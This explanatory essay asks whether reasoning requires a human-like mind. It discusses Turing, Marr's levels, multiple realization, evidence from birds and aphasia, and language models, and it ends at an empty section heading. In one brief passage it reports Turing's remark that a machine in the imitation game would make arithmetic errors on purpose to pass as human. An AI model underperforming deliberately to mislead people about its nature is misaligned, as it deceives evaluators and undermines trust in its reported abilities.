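# Does Reasoning Require a Human-Like Mind?

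## What does it mean to say that reasoning needs a human-like mind?

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from what one already knows or is willing to suppose. A detective does it, and so does a mathematician proving a theorem or a cook working out why the bread did not rise. The undisputed cases of advanced reasoning all come from humans, who have much the same kind of brain. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how closely anything else would have to resemble that brain, or the way people think, in order to reason.

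The dispute is older than computers. In his *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes accepted that someone might build a machine that speaks words, but he could not imagine one that could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2025) discusses that passage alongside the work of the mathematician Alan Turing, because both men treated intelligent conversation as a mark of reason.

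Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He then raised the objection that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does, and lose the game for that reason, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. On his account, then, success in the game is evidence of thinking but not a requirement for it.

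Turing also tried to keep consciousness out of the question of whether machines can think. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had declared in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that by this standard, nobody can know that another person thinks either. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering the question about machines. Whether a system reasons, whether it reasons as people do, and whether it is conscious are separate questions that may have different answers.

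### Language models and reasoning models

Most of the present argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple numerical units with adjustable connections, which engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. They feed it a passage such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", compare its prediction with the actual next word, and adjust the connections to make that word slightly more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again on the result. Developers usually add further training, such as training on people's ratings of the model's answers. Rothschild recalls that hardly anyone in the mid-2010s expected such a procedure to produce original verse, fair summaries and reasonable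 inferences, and the surprise did much to reopen the old question.

Each run of the network sends the text through a fixed number of layers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain that this is a limit because some problems take an unpredictable number of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and a computation of fixed depth cannot in general accommodate them. A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the text so that the next run can start from it. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. They first obtained them by showing the model a few worked examples before the question, and soon found that adding an instruction to "think step by step" could also work. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that, under idealised conditions, a transformer (the network design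 behind most language models) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, t(n) steps.

A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in writing intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. According to *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), this training typically has two parts. Engineers first train the model on selected examples of worked solutions. They then give it problems in formal fields where a program can check the result, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to a reward. They can also set how many tokens the model may use before it answers, and a higher limit can let it solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

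The steps in reasoning need not be in words. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that repeats an internal computation instead of writing out steps. Millière and Rathkopf show how it handles a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because "the ___ were too big". The model gave "jars" the higher probability after a few repetitions, but switched to "glow sticks" after more.

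### Three senses of "reasoning"

Calling a system a "reasoning model" does not settle whether it reasons, partly because "reasoning" has no agreed meaning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the definitions in use, several of them from a single survey of the field, and finds that it is not at all clear what researchers mean by the term. At least three meanings are worth separating.

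Reasoning can mean getting right answers to problems that take several steps. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) gives roughly this meaning for research on language technology, and developers use it when they report a model's "reasoning" as the percentage of test problems it solved. Anyone can measure this kind of reasoning, but the percentage doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

Reasoning can also mean a process that derives conclusions and works on new cases. Nwadike and colleagues contrast this with memorisation, the near-exact reproduction of a text already seen, and with what they call comprehension, the use of learned associations that survive rewording. They illustrate the differences with items from published tests. In one, the solver must name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. This takes recall, because someone who has never met the phrase "appeal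 to ignorance" can hardly work it out. In another, the solver must say where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the answer. A third item describes an education programme that helped the young children in a study, followed by the conclusion that a similar programme would help all children. To choose which of four statements exposes the flaw, the solver has to follow the claim and test the options against it.

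They define the process precisely. Starting from an input x, a system passes through a series of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and halts at the first state sₖ that satisfies a stopping condition, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the next operation and the stopping point must depend on the states along the way. By this standard, a program that always applies the same three operations in the same order does not reason, however good its answers are. This is stricter than ordinary usage, which would count a single obvious inference as reasoning. Rothschild requires only that a system regularly make reasonably good inferences across a wide range of subjects, in a way that goes beyond memorising. Under either definition, the same question may require reasoning from one system and not from another. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that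 has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work out its fourth problem, while the second may solve its next one almost automatically.

Finally, reasoning can mean an act, performed by a thinker who sees that the premises support the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Boghossian's "taking condition" says that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. Suppose someone believes that it has rained, and a blow to the head then causes them to believe that the ground is wet. They have not inferred the second belief from the first. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) discusses this account and two less demanding ones. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, a step between thoughts with a sentence-like structure is an inference if it obeys a formal rule built into the system, whether or not the thinker is aware of the rule.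 Cameron Buckner counts judgements of similarity as inferences, such as those of lions that have learned to attack a giraffe only when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. Both of these accounts make inference much closer to a mere process. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another.

Two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it reasons, because one judges reasoning by whether the answers are right and the other believes reasoning requires a thinker.

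### What "human-like" can mean

"Human-like" is no more precise. A system may resemble people in its answers, including the wrong ones. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that what an argument is about affects how well models judge its logic, as it does with people. In an invented exchange in Turing's paper, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later remarks that a machine built for the imitation game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. Such mistakes would not be evidence that the machine adds as people do.

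A system that gives the same answers as people may not follow the same steps. Schoolchildren, for example, add from the right-hand column and carry, while a machine may reach the same sums another way. A system can also resemble people in its overall architecture, the lasting organisation within which the steps take place. This includes whether it keeps a separate memory or handles symbols according to explicit rules.

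A human-like mind could also mean one made of biological material. Turing gave little importance to one supposed likeness, that computers and nervous systems both use electricity. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer, was to run entirely on wheels and cards. Since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing reasoned that electricity could not matter in theory. He thought anyone looking for similarities should look for mathematical ones in how the two systems function.

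The remaining kind of likeness is in how a mind learned. Between about three and seven, children learn to keep track of what other people believe, helped by pretend play, shared attention and talk about what others want. Language models acquire whatever they have of this ability almost entirely from text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note that the models need several orders of magnitude more language than a child before the ability begins to appear, and take this as a sign that equal test scores do not show similar computations.

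The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of description, which are the usual way to keep such comparisons apart. The computational level describes what a system works out and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes its physical material. In a mechanical adding machine, these are addition, carrying digits from column to column, and gears. A pocket calculator also adds, but it may or may not use the same steps, and it has no gears.

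The claim that reasoning must be human-like has no definite meaning until someone says at which of Marr's levels the likeness must hold. A system that gives the same right answers as humans resembles them at the computational level. Making the same errors is often evidence of similarity at the algorithmic level, since different methods that agree on easy cases tend to fail in different places. Similarity in architecture involves both the algorithmic and implementational levels. Similarity in learning history falls outside Marr's levels because it concerns how a system came to be as it is.

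### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance helps in interpreting test results. Competence is a system's capacity to meet the standard of success on a kind of task under good conditions. Performance is how well the system does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the difference with two students. One cheats in an exam and scores well without knowing the subject, while the other knows the subject but fails from anxiety. Psychologists allow for both cases when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers testing language models almost always allow for only the first, discounting successes as possible cheating but taking failures at face value.

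Like an anxious student, a language model can fail a test of an ability it has. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, which required no question. The models often showed a better command of grammar in these probabilities than in their answers, because answering also requires the skill of judging sentences. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything, like this extra demand, that makes a system fail but lies outside the capacity being tested.

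This idea would be easy to abuse. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that explaining away poor performance requires independent evidence, even for people, because otherwise any theory could be defended against any result. They also point out that a test validated on people relies on assumptions about how people work. A high score supports a conclusion about a person's capacity partly because psychologists know something about the mechanisms that produce such scores in humans, and that knowledge doesn't support the same conclusion about a model with the same score.

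### The argument on each side

The case that reasoning need not mirror the brain, which owes most to Millière and Rathkopf, can be put in four lines.

1. A system reasons about a kind of problem if it has a general procedure that leads from premises to conclusions they support, including in cases it has not met before.
2. More than one procedure fits that description, and people use only some of them.
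3. The same procedure can run in different physical materials.
4. Therefore a system can reason even if its steps, its material or both differ from those of a human brain.

Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A model that relied on a lookup table, a stored list of sums with their answers, would not be competent at addition, because it could not answer any sum missing from the list. A model that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no human adds that way. The claim about materials is a form of multiple realization, the thesis that different physical or computational means can produce the same mental capacity. But the argument depends mostly on its opening premise, which treats reasoning as a process. Anyone who thinks of reasoning as the act of a thinker who appreciates the premises will reject that starting point.

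The opposing argument has several versions with a common shape.

1. Reasoning takes more than reaching supported conclusions: the reasoner must understand the premises, or be able to combine ideas as flexibly as people do.
2. Only a system with a certain human feature can do that, whether the feature is a living brain, a body that acts in the world or an architecture of the human type.
3. Language models lack the feature, and their training on human writing explains why their answers look reasoned all the same.
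4. Therefore language models do not reason, however well they score.

The second premise needs the most support here, and its defenders disagree about what the feature is. One reason to accept it is that people are the only indisputable example of thinking with language. Models also learn from what people wrote, so the human mind looks like the natural standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept the human mind as a starting point but deny that it sets necessary conditions. They argue that if a capacity is defined partly by the material that carries it out, a silicon computer lacks that capacity by definition and no experiment could bear on the question. They conclude that researchers should judge competence at the algorithmic level.

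This reply works against someone who defines "reasoning" as requiring neurons, but it is much weaker against someone who claims that only brains or bodies give rise to understanding, in the way that only some materials conduct electricity. That claim is empirical and would need evidence.

### Four positions

The most demanding view is that reasoning needs a brain or a body. The philosopher John Searle held that a thinking thing must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, though he allowed that an artificial device without neurons might have them. His "Chinese Room" thought experiment of 1980 was meant to show that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Supporters of embodied cognition, such as Alva Noë, stress the body and its interaction with its surroundings. Their view implies that all reasoning needs a body only if it applies to every kind of reasoning, and many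 researchers would restrict it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, puts reasoning that depends on physical interaction in one category and logic, mathematics and much everyday judgement in another.

Others think reasoning requires a human-like architecture, whatever it is made of. Rothschild names Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman (2002) and Gary Marcus (2003) among those who argued that neural networks could reach human-level reasoning only if combined with a classical system, one that manipulates structured symbols by rules. Brenden Lake and Quilty-Dunn, each with colleagues, have defended a role for symbols more cautiously. Rothschild thinks the success of language models heavily favours the networks side of this debate, but he also thinks the models reason as broadly as they do because natural language is itself a system of symbols. The computer scientist Yann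 LeCun also wants a different architecture, because he thinks models that generate text token by token lack an internal model of the world. He objects to what such systems cannot do, and a system without those limits would not need a human-like design.

On a more permissive view, reasoning requires a general process, which can be of any kind. Millière and Rathkopf hold this view, and so in effect do Nwadike and colleagues, who define reasoning as adaptive search without saying what should do the searching. For evidence of reasoning, Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to examine the network's internal mechanisms, while Nwadike and colleagues would check whether the written steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model really got its answer.

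The least demanding view is that performance is enough for reasoning. People often credit Turing with this view, although he offered his imitation game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* about general intelligence, not just reasoning. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes their three levels of evidence: adequate conversation; olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which would include deriving relativity from older physics. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading language models have already reached the first two levels.

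Performance can be treated as evidence of intelligence or as all there is to intelligence. Anyone who takes the second view must count a large enough lookup table as intelligent. Chen and colleagues can reject the lookup table because they present their ladder as evidence, of the kind people use to judge one another, but they still have to argue about how good that evidence is. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks measure specific capabilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence.

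## Can different machinery do the same reasoning?

Since the 1960s, philosophers have debated multiple realization, the idea that different machinery can produce the same mental capacity. They began with pain and hunger but meant their arguments to cover every mental state, including reasoning.

### Octopuses and money

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this comparison implies a one-to-one match, since all water is H₂O and all H₂O is water. Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), thought such a match very unlikely. If pain is a certain physical-chemical state, then mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain must all be in that state when they feel it. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced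 the same state more than once, as it produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. But the theory requires this match for every mental state, so it would be false if, for example, a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal differed in the relevant chemistry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to three lines:

1. Different physical kinds can realize any given mental kind.
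2. If different physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore no mental kind is identical to a specific physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first premise is partly a prediction about what biologists will find. Putnam said he was offering a more plausible hypothesis than the brain-state theory, not ruling that theory out by logic alone. On his hypothesis, a mental state is a functional state, meaning that its causes, effects and relations to other states make it what it is. He pictured an organism as an abstract machine with a table. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement, but it doesn't specify what the states physically consist of.

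Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good, concerns monetary exchanges. Some people pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. Every such payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of items with nothing interesting in common. Fodor thought psychology was probably related to neurology in the same way:

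1. Psychology reduces to neurology only if a law of nature pairs each psychological kind with one neurological kind.
2. A law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.
3. Systems without neurons, such as automata, could fall under psychological kinds.
4. Therefore no such law exists, and psychology does not reduce to neurology, even if every mental event is a physical event.

The third premise assumes that a machine could have a psychology, so the argument cannot prove that a machine could reason. Fodor thought the premise was increasingly likely to be true. He remarked that nobody had expected the unity of science to be overturned by Newell, Shaw and Simon, whose 1956 computer program proved theorems in logic.

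Fodor's account also predicts that different mechanisms will fail in different circumstances. Generalisations in psychology have exceptions, which he expected the lower-level sciences to explain. For example, alcohol can impair a person's arithmetic, while a weak battery can make a pocket calculator fail.

### One inference by three procedures

Reasoning suits this treatment better than pain does, because logicians can say exactly what counts as a correct answer without mentioning who or what gives it. Suppose the keys are in the coat or the bag, and they are not in the coat. Then they are in the bag. With P for "the keys are in the coat" and Q for "the keys are in the bag", the argument is "P or Q; not P; therefore Q". An argument is valid if there is no way for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. At least three procedures can take an argument and correctly return "valid" or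 "not valid".

One procedure is to draw up a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false and checks each of them.

| P | Q | P or Q | not P | Conclusion: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | true |
| true | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | false |

Both premises are true only in the third row. The conclusion is true there as well, so the argument is valid.

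Another procedure applies a rule of inference. The system stores the pattern "from *A or B* and *not A*, write *B*". It matches A with P and B with Q, finds both premises on its list, writes Q, and confirms that Q is the conclusion it was checking. It never works out which statements are true.

A system can also work by refutation, supposing that the conclusion is false and looking for a contradiction. It starts with the premises "P or Q" and "not P", and adds the supposition "not Q". The first premise leaves two cases, P and Q. P contradicts "not P" and Q contradicts "not Q", so the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true.

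The procedures agree here but behave differently on other arguments. A truth table doubles in size with every statement added, so an argument with twenty separate statements needs 1,048,576 rows, while the rule may still need only one step. The procedures also handle bad arguments differently, such as "P or Q; P; therefore not Q". The truth table shows the mistake in its top row, where both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Refutation finds the same counterexample, because one of its cases never reaches a contradiction. The rule doesn't match the argument at all, so a system with only that rule could not tell a bad argument from a good one that needs some other rule. To judge arguments in general, it would need a full set of rules and a way to determine when to stop searching.

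In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, giving the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same steps, built from the same basic operations. In Marr's terms, weakly equivalent systems match at the computational level, and strongly equivalent systems also match at the algorithmic level. A truth-table program and a refutation program are weakly equivalent. Right answers can support a claim of weak equivalence but never establish strong equivalence, so Pylyshyn looked to other evidence, such as how long a system takes on different problems. For example, a reasoner that uses truth tables should slow down with each extra statement, even an irrelevant one.

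If reasoning required strong equivalence, some people would not count as reasoning. A student who draws up a truth table to find the keys and a friend who sees at once where they must be are only weakly equivalent, yet both reason. Psychologists also disagree about how people usually reason. Lance Rips argued that people apply mental rules of inference, while Philip Johnson-Laird argued that they imagine the possibilities the premises allow, which is closer to a truth table. If Johnson-Laird is right, nobody would conclude that a machine that follows rules does not reason. Strong equivalence matters to the separate question of whether a system reasons *as people do*.

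Pylyshyn also argued for describing people at a level above their neurons. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pedestrian sees a car accident, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and what people know about emergency numbers can predict that the next digit will be 1. A record of the pedestrian's nerve signals and muscle contractions would not support the same prediction about another witness, who may have learned the number differently or may dial with the other hand.

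### Is reasoning like jade?

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) granted that different physical states can realize pain, but thought philosophers had overlooked a consequence. He concluded that if pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, there can be no single science of pain, only a human one, a reptilian one and so on. Kim compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If all the green jade anyone had ever examined were jadeite, the samples would be good evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, so "jade is green" is really two laws under one name. Similarly, researchers who find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious have no reason to expect the same of Martians, because the effect depends on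 how human brains are wired.

Even if Kim is right, machines might still reason. His argument casts doubt on drawing conclusions about a machine from findings about human reasoners. Millière and Buckner had the same worry about giving models tests validated on people. Colin Klein has made a similar complaint about brittleness, pointing out that most of what engineers discover about brittle steel does not apply to brittle glass.

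Fodor's answer was that some regularities are real even though physics has no term for what they are about. On his view, separate sciences exist because of how the world is put together, not because physics is too difficult to apply to money or minds. In *Why is there anything except physics?*, Loewer (2009) complains that Fodor, in defending this view against Kim, wavers between a claim about the world and a claim about what people can know. Physicists already accept varied realizations in the case of temperature. It is the average energy of moving molecules in a gas and something slightly different in a solid, and even a vacuum can have one. Physicists explain each case separately but use a single concept.

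A better answer to Kim is that some facts about reasoning hold whatever the machinery. Stephen Cook's 1971 work implies that a method for judging all arguments like the one about the keys, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their length, would also yield fast methods for many other problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, the limit applies to brains, silicon chips and anything else that an ordinary computer could efficiently imitate. This generalisation does not split in two as "jade is green" does, because we can apply it without first examining the wiring.

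### How finely to compare

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale doubt that living things provide many examples of multiple realization. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), they accuse philosophers of comparing minds loosely but brains in fine detail. Putnam treated hunger as the same state in people and octopuses because it makes both look for food, but he treated their brain states as different because the details differ. A detailed comparison would show differences between the hungers too, such as which foods each animal wants and how it looks for them. A loose comparison of brains would show common areas, which neuroscientists routinely rely on, as when they study macaques to learn about human vision. Korbinian Brodmann's map of the cortex, published in 1909 and still in use, drew on 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers.

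A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports several replies. Ken Aizawa denies that comparing brains across species requires the brains to work in the same way. Carrie Figdor points to "degeneracy", the biologists' term for structurally different parts doing the same job. In some imaging studies, the brain areas used for a task vary from person to person, and in the same person from one occasion to another.

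The objection is strongest for states such as hunger, where nobody has said exactly what would make two cases the same. Bechtel and Mundale themselves say that sameness makes sense only relative to some purpose. In the argument about the keys, the purpose is to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, so two systems do the same thing if they give the same verdicts. Bechtel and Mundale also limit their claim to "organic life forms", which excludes computers.

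### Which differences count

Lawrence Shapiro asked what makes two mechanisms different enough to matter. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull a cork in the same way, because both metals are rigid enough and the rest of the design is the same. Multiple realization requires mechanisms that do the same job in different ways. But Shapiro thought this led to a dilemma. Mechanisms that share most of the properties that matter to the job are not really different, but if they share few, hardly any laws will be true of both except what he called "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

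Shapiro and Thomas Polger later turned this idea into a test. Two systems must do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, and the differences must help explain why they do the same thing, not just why they do it slightly differently. A single program running on two makes of chip fails the test, as do the two corkscrews. The truth table and the refutation procedure pass, because checking rows produces the verdict in one and eliminating cases produces the same verdict in the other. Cook's result rebuts the charge of dullness, at least for this kind of reasoning.

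The test is harder to apply to living things. In 2012 Shapiro and Polger denied that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects were a real case of multiple realization, but they accepted it in their 2016 book after revising the test. Mazviita Chirimuuta complains that they lean too heavily on toy examples like the corkscrew. She thinks their test would exclude many cases in which an organism maintains a function although its parts have changed, and those are the cases biologists find interesting.

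In one experiment, researchers rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but much worse than normal ferrets, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So the capacity was not quite the same and the machinery was not entirely different. Evidence that different machinery can do the same reasoning can fall short in both ways too.

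### Reasoning in birds

The last common ancestor of crows and people lived more than 300 million years ago. In mammals, reasoning relies heavily on the neocortex, a layered sheet of tissue that covers the brain. Birds have no such sheet, and much of the corresponding part of their forebrain, the pallium, consists of clusters of neurons. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports that crows and parrots have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains.

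In *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2009) tested six crows from a species that makes and uses tools in the wild. They gave the crows a tube containing food and a trap that the food would fall into if it moved the wrong way. Three crows learned to avoid the trap and kept avoiding it after the researchers removed visual features that had accompanied success, so they had not simply learned to follow those features. These three failed when the tube contained both a trap and a plain hole. They then solved a problem that used a table instead of a tube and looked quite different, but depended on the same causal relation. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows had reasoned about causes and by analogy. The evidence comes from only three birds, and their failure with the hole suggests that they only partly understood the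 apparatus.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports another experiment, this one on planning. The researchers showed crows a baited apparatus and took it away. Five minutes later the crows could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they got access to the apparatus. The crows picked the tool that would work on the apparatus they had seen, passing over tools that had been useful before and a small piece of food they could have eaten at once.

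A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that they involve planning. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, found that ravens would choose a tool or a token for use up to 17 hours later. Johan Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated that study with a learner that formed no plans. It only attached values to actions and objects that had led to food, yet it behaved much as a planner would. At best, then, the ravens' success establishes weak equivalence with a planner. Boeckle's results are harder to explain by past reward, because the best choice changed with the apparatus. However, the crows had been trained on the sequence of events and may have linked each tool with its apparatus.

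In *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (2019), Irene Pepperberg and colleagues gave a parrot called Griffin almost the same problem as the one about the keys. They hid one treat in each of two pairs of cups and then showed him that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair had to contain a treat, while each cup in the second pair had a 50% chance of containing one. Griffin reliably chose the certain cup. He may have ruled out one alternative and inferred the other, but he could also have reached the same choice by a fourth procedure, in which he started with a rough sense that each cup was equally likely to hold a treat and then shifted all the probability in the first pair to the remaining cup.

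We can learn more about the steps behind an answer from which problems are harder to solve than from successes alone. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained carrion crows to pick the odd shape out of six. When the researchers switched to four-sided figures, the crows did better, without further training, if the figures had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. People show the same advantage, but the baboons in a 2021 study by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues did not, although a baboon's brain is far more like ours than a crow's is. The task involves perception more than reasoning, and the two experiments trained the animals differently, but in this case having a similar brain was a poor guide to performing similarly.

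Recent anatomical studies have made it less clear how different bird and mammal brains are. *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (Stacho, Herold et al., 2020) found fibres in the sensory regions of pigeon and owl brains that cross at right angles, much as they do in mammalian cortex. Two 2025 studies in *Science* traced how such brains develop. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al.) compared chicks, geckos and mice and found that neurons with similar functions arise at different times and in different regions, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al.) found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals, while many of their excitatory neurons have diverged. None of these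 studies examined crows solving problems. Together with the behavioural evidence, they suggest that simple reasoning does not need a layered neocortex but may need circuits with a similar pattern of connections.

### Reasoning without language

Brain damage can impair one ability and spare another that normally goes with it. Rosemary Varley has studied people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after a stroke or other injury. In a 2000 report in *Current Biology*, she and Michael Siegal described a man, S.A., who had lost most of his grammar. He could still reason about causes and work out what another person would falsely believe.

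*Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) tested arithmetic in three men with large injuries to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men had great difficulty understanding sentences such as "The boy chased the girl", where only word order shows who chased whom. Yet they could subtract and divide, where the order of the numbers also matters, and they could solve problems with brackets inside brackets. Some struggled with number words, but the procedures for calculating were intact in all three. If calculation depended on the machinery of grammar, the men should have lost both abilities.

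Brain imaging supports the same conclusion in healthy people. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) first located each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity when the volunteer read sentences and when they read meaningless strings. Locating the areas individually matters because their positions vary slightly between people, and averaging across brains can mix their activity with that of neighbouring areas. The language areas showed little or no response during other tasks, including arithmetic and holding items in memory. In *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) compared inferences that depend on words such as "or" and "not" with inferences that depend on who did what to whom. The logical inferences relied mainly on regions outside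 the traditional language areas.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) reviewed this evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They conclude that the language network is not needed for any form of thought that researchers have tested, and that it shows little activity during mathematics, logic and reasoning about other minds. Many demanding tasks instead engage the multiple-demand network, a set of regions at the front and sides of both hemispheres.

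Much of the earlier evidence came from arithmetic, not abstract logic. *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning Reveals that the Language of Thought is not Natural Language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap. The researchers scanned healthy adults during tasks that required finding general rules and drawing conclusions from premises, and they gave logic tasks to people with severe aphasia. The tasks did not engage the healthy adults' language areas, and the people with aphasia could still do the reasoning.

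Some evidence, however, links reasoning to language. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005), in *Is problem solving dependent on language?*, found that stroke patients with worse language also did worse at working out the hidden rule in a card-sorting test. Healthy people also did worse when they had to keep repeating a word, which stopped them from talking to themselves. Strokes often damage regions next to the language areas, which could explain the patients' results but not those of the healthy group. Silent speech may help with some kinds of reasoning without carrying out the reasoning itself.

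Everyone in the aphasia studies had learned language, and usually arithmetic, before their injury, so language may have helped build abilities that no longer need it. And although human brains use separate networks for language and reasoning, it does not follow that a system that uses the same machinery for both cannot reason.

Healthy human brains may even have two ways of reaching the same logical result. *Dissociation of Mechanisms Underlying Syllogistic Reasoning* (Goel, Buchel and colleagues, 2000) compared arguments about familiar things with arguments of the same logical form that used only letters. The familiar arguments engaged a system in the left temporal lobe and the abstract ones a system in the parietal lobes, though some regions took part in both. Shapiro could object that these are not quite the same capacity, since people make different mistakes when an argument has familiar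 content. That objection holds if the capacity is defined by everything people do, including their mistakes. But human brains seem to have more than one way of reasoning if the capacity is the ability to tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

### What crows and patients have in common

All these reasoners have neurons, and they may be similar at the molecular level too. John Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters have altered a single protein in the chain and produced animals that learn normally but cannot keep what they learn. Bickle expects evolution to have preserved such machinery wherever behaviour depends on it, because changes to it are nearly always harmful. Aizawa replies that the proteins and the genes that code for them differ between species, so there is some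 variety even here, though only within living cells.

The birds and the patients are evidence against the view that reasoning needs a neocortex or a working language system. They are little evidence against Searle's view that a thinking thing must share the causal powers of a brain, since crow brains and injured human brains may well have those powers. They also don't show whether reasoning requires a body, because they all grew up moving about and handling things.

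Computers, unlike animals, provide evidence about whether the same reasoning can occur in different materials. A program running the truth-table procedure on silicon goes through the same rows as a student with a pencil. If reasoning is a process, the program and the student are doing the same reasoning in different materials, though the reasoning is very simple.

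## Are right answers enough, or does the method matter?

One program could work out its answers by drawing up truth tables, while another gave exactly the same answers because someone had stored them in it beforehand. Anyone who thinks right answers are all there is to reasoning has to say both programs reason equally well. The best-known argument against that view is about conversation rather than logic.

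### A machine that stored every conversation

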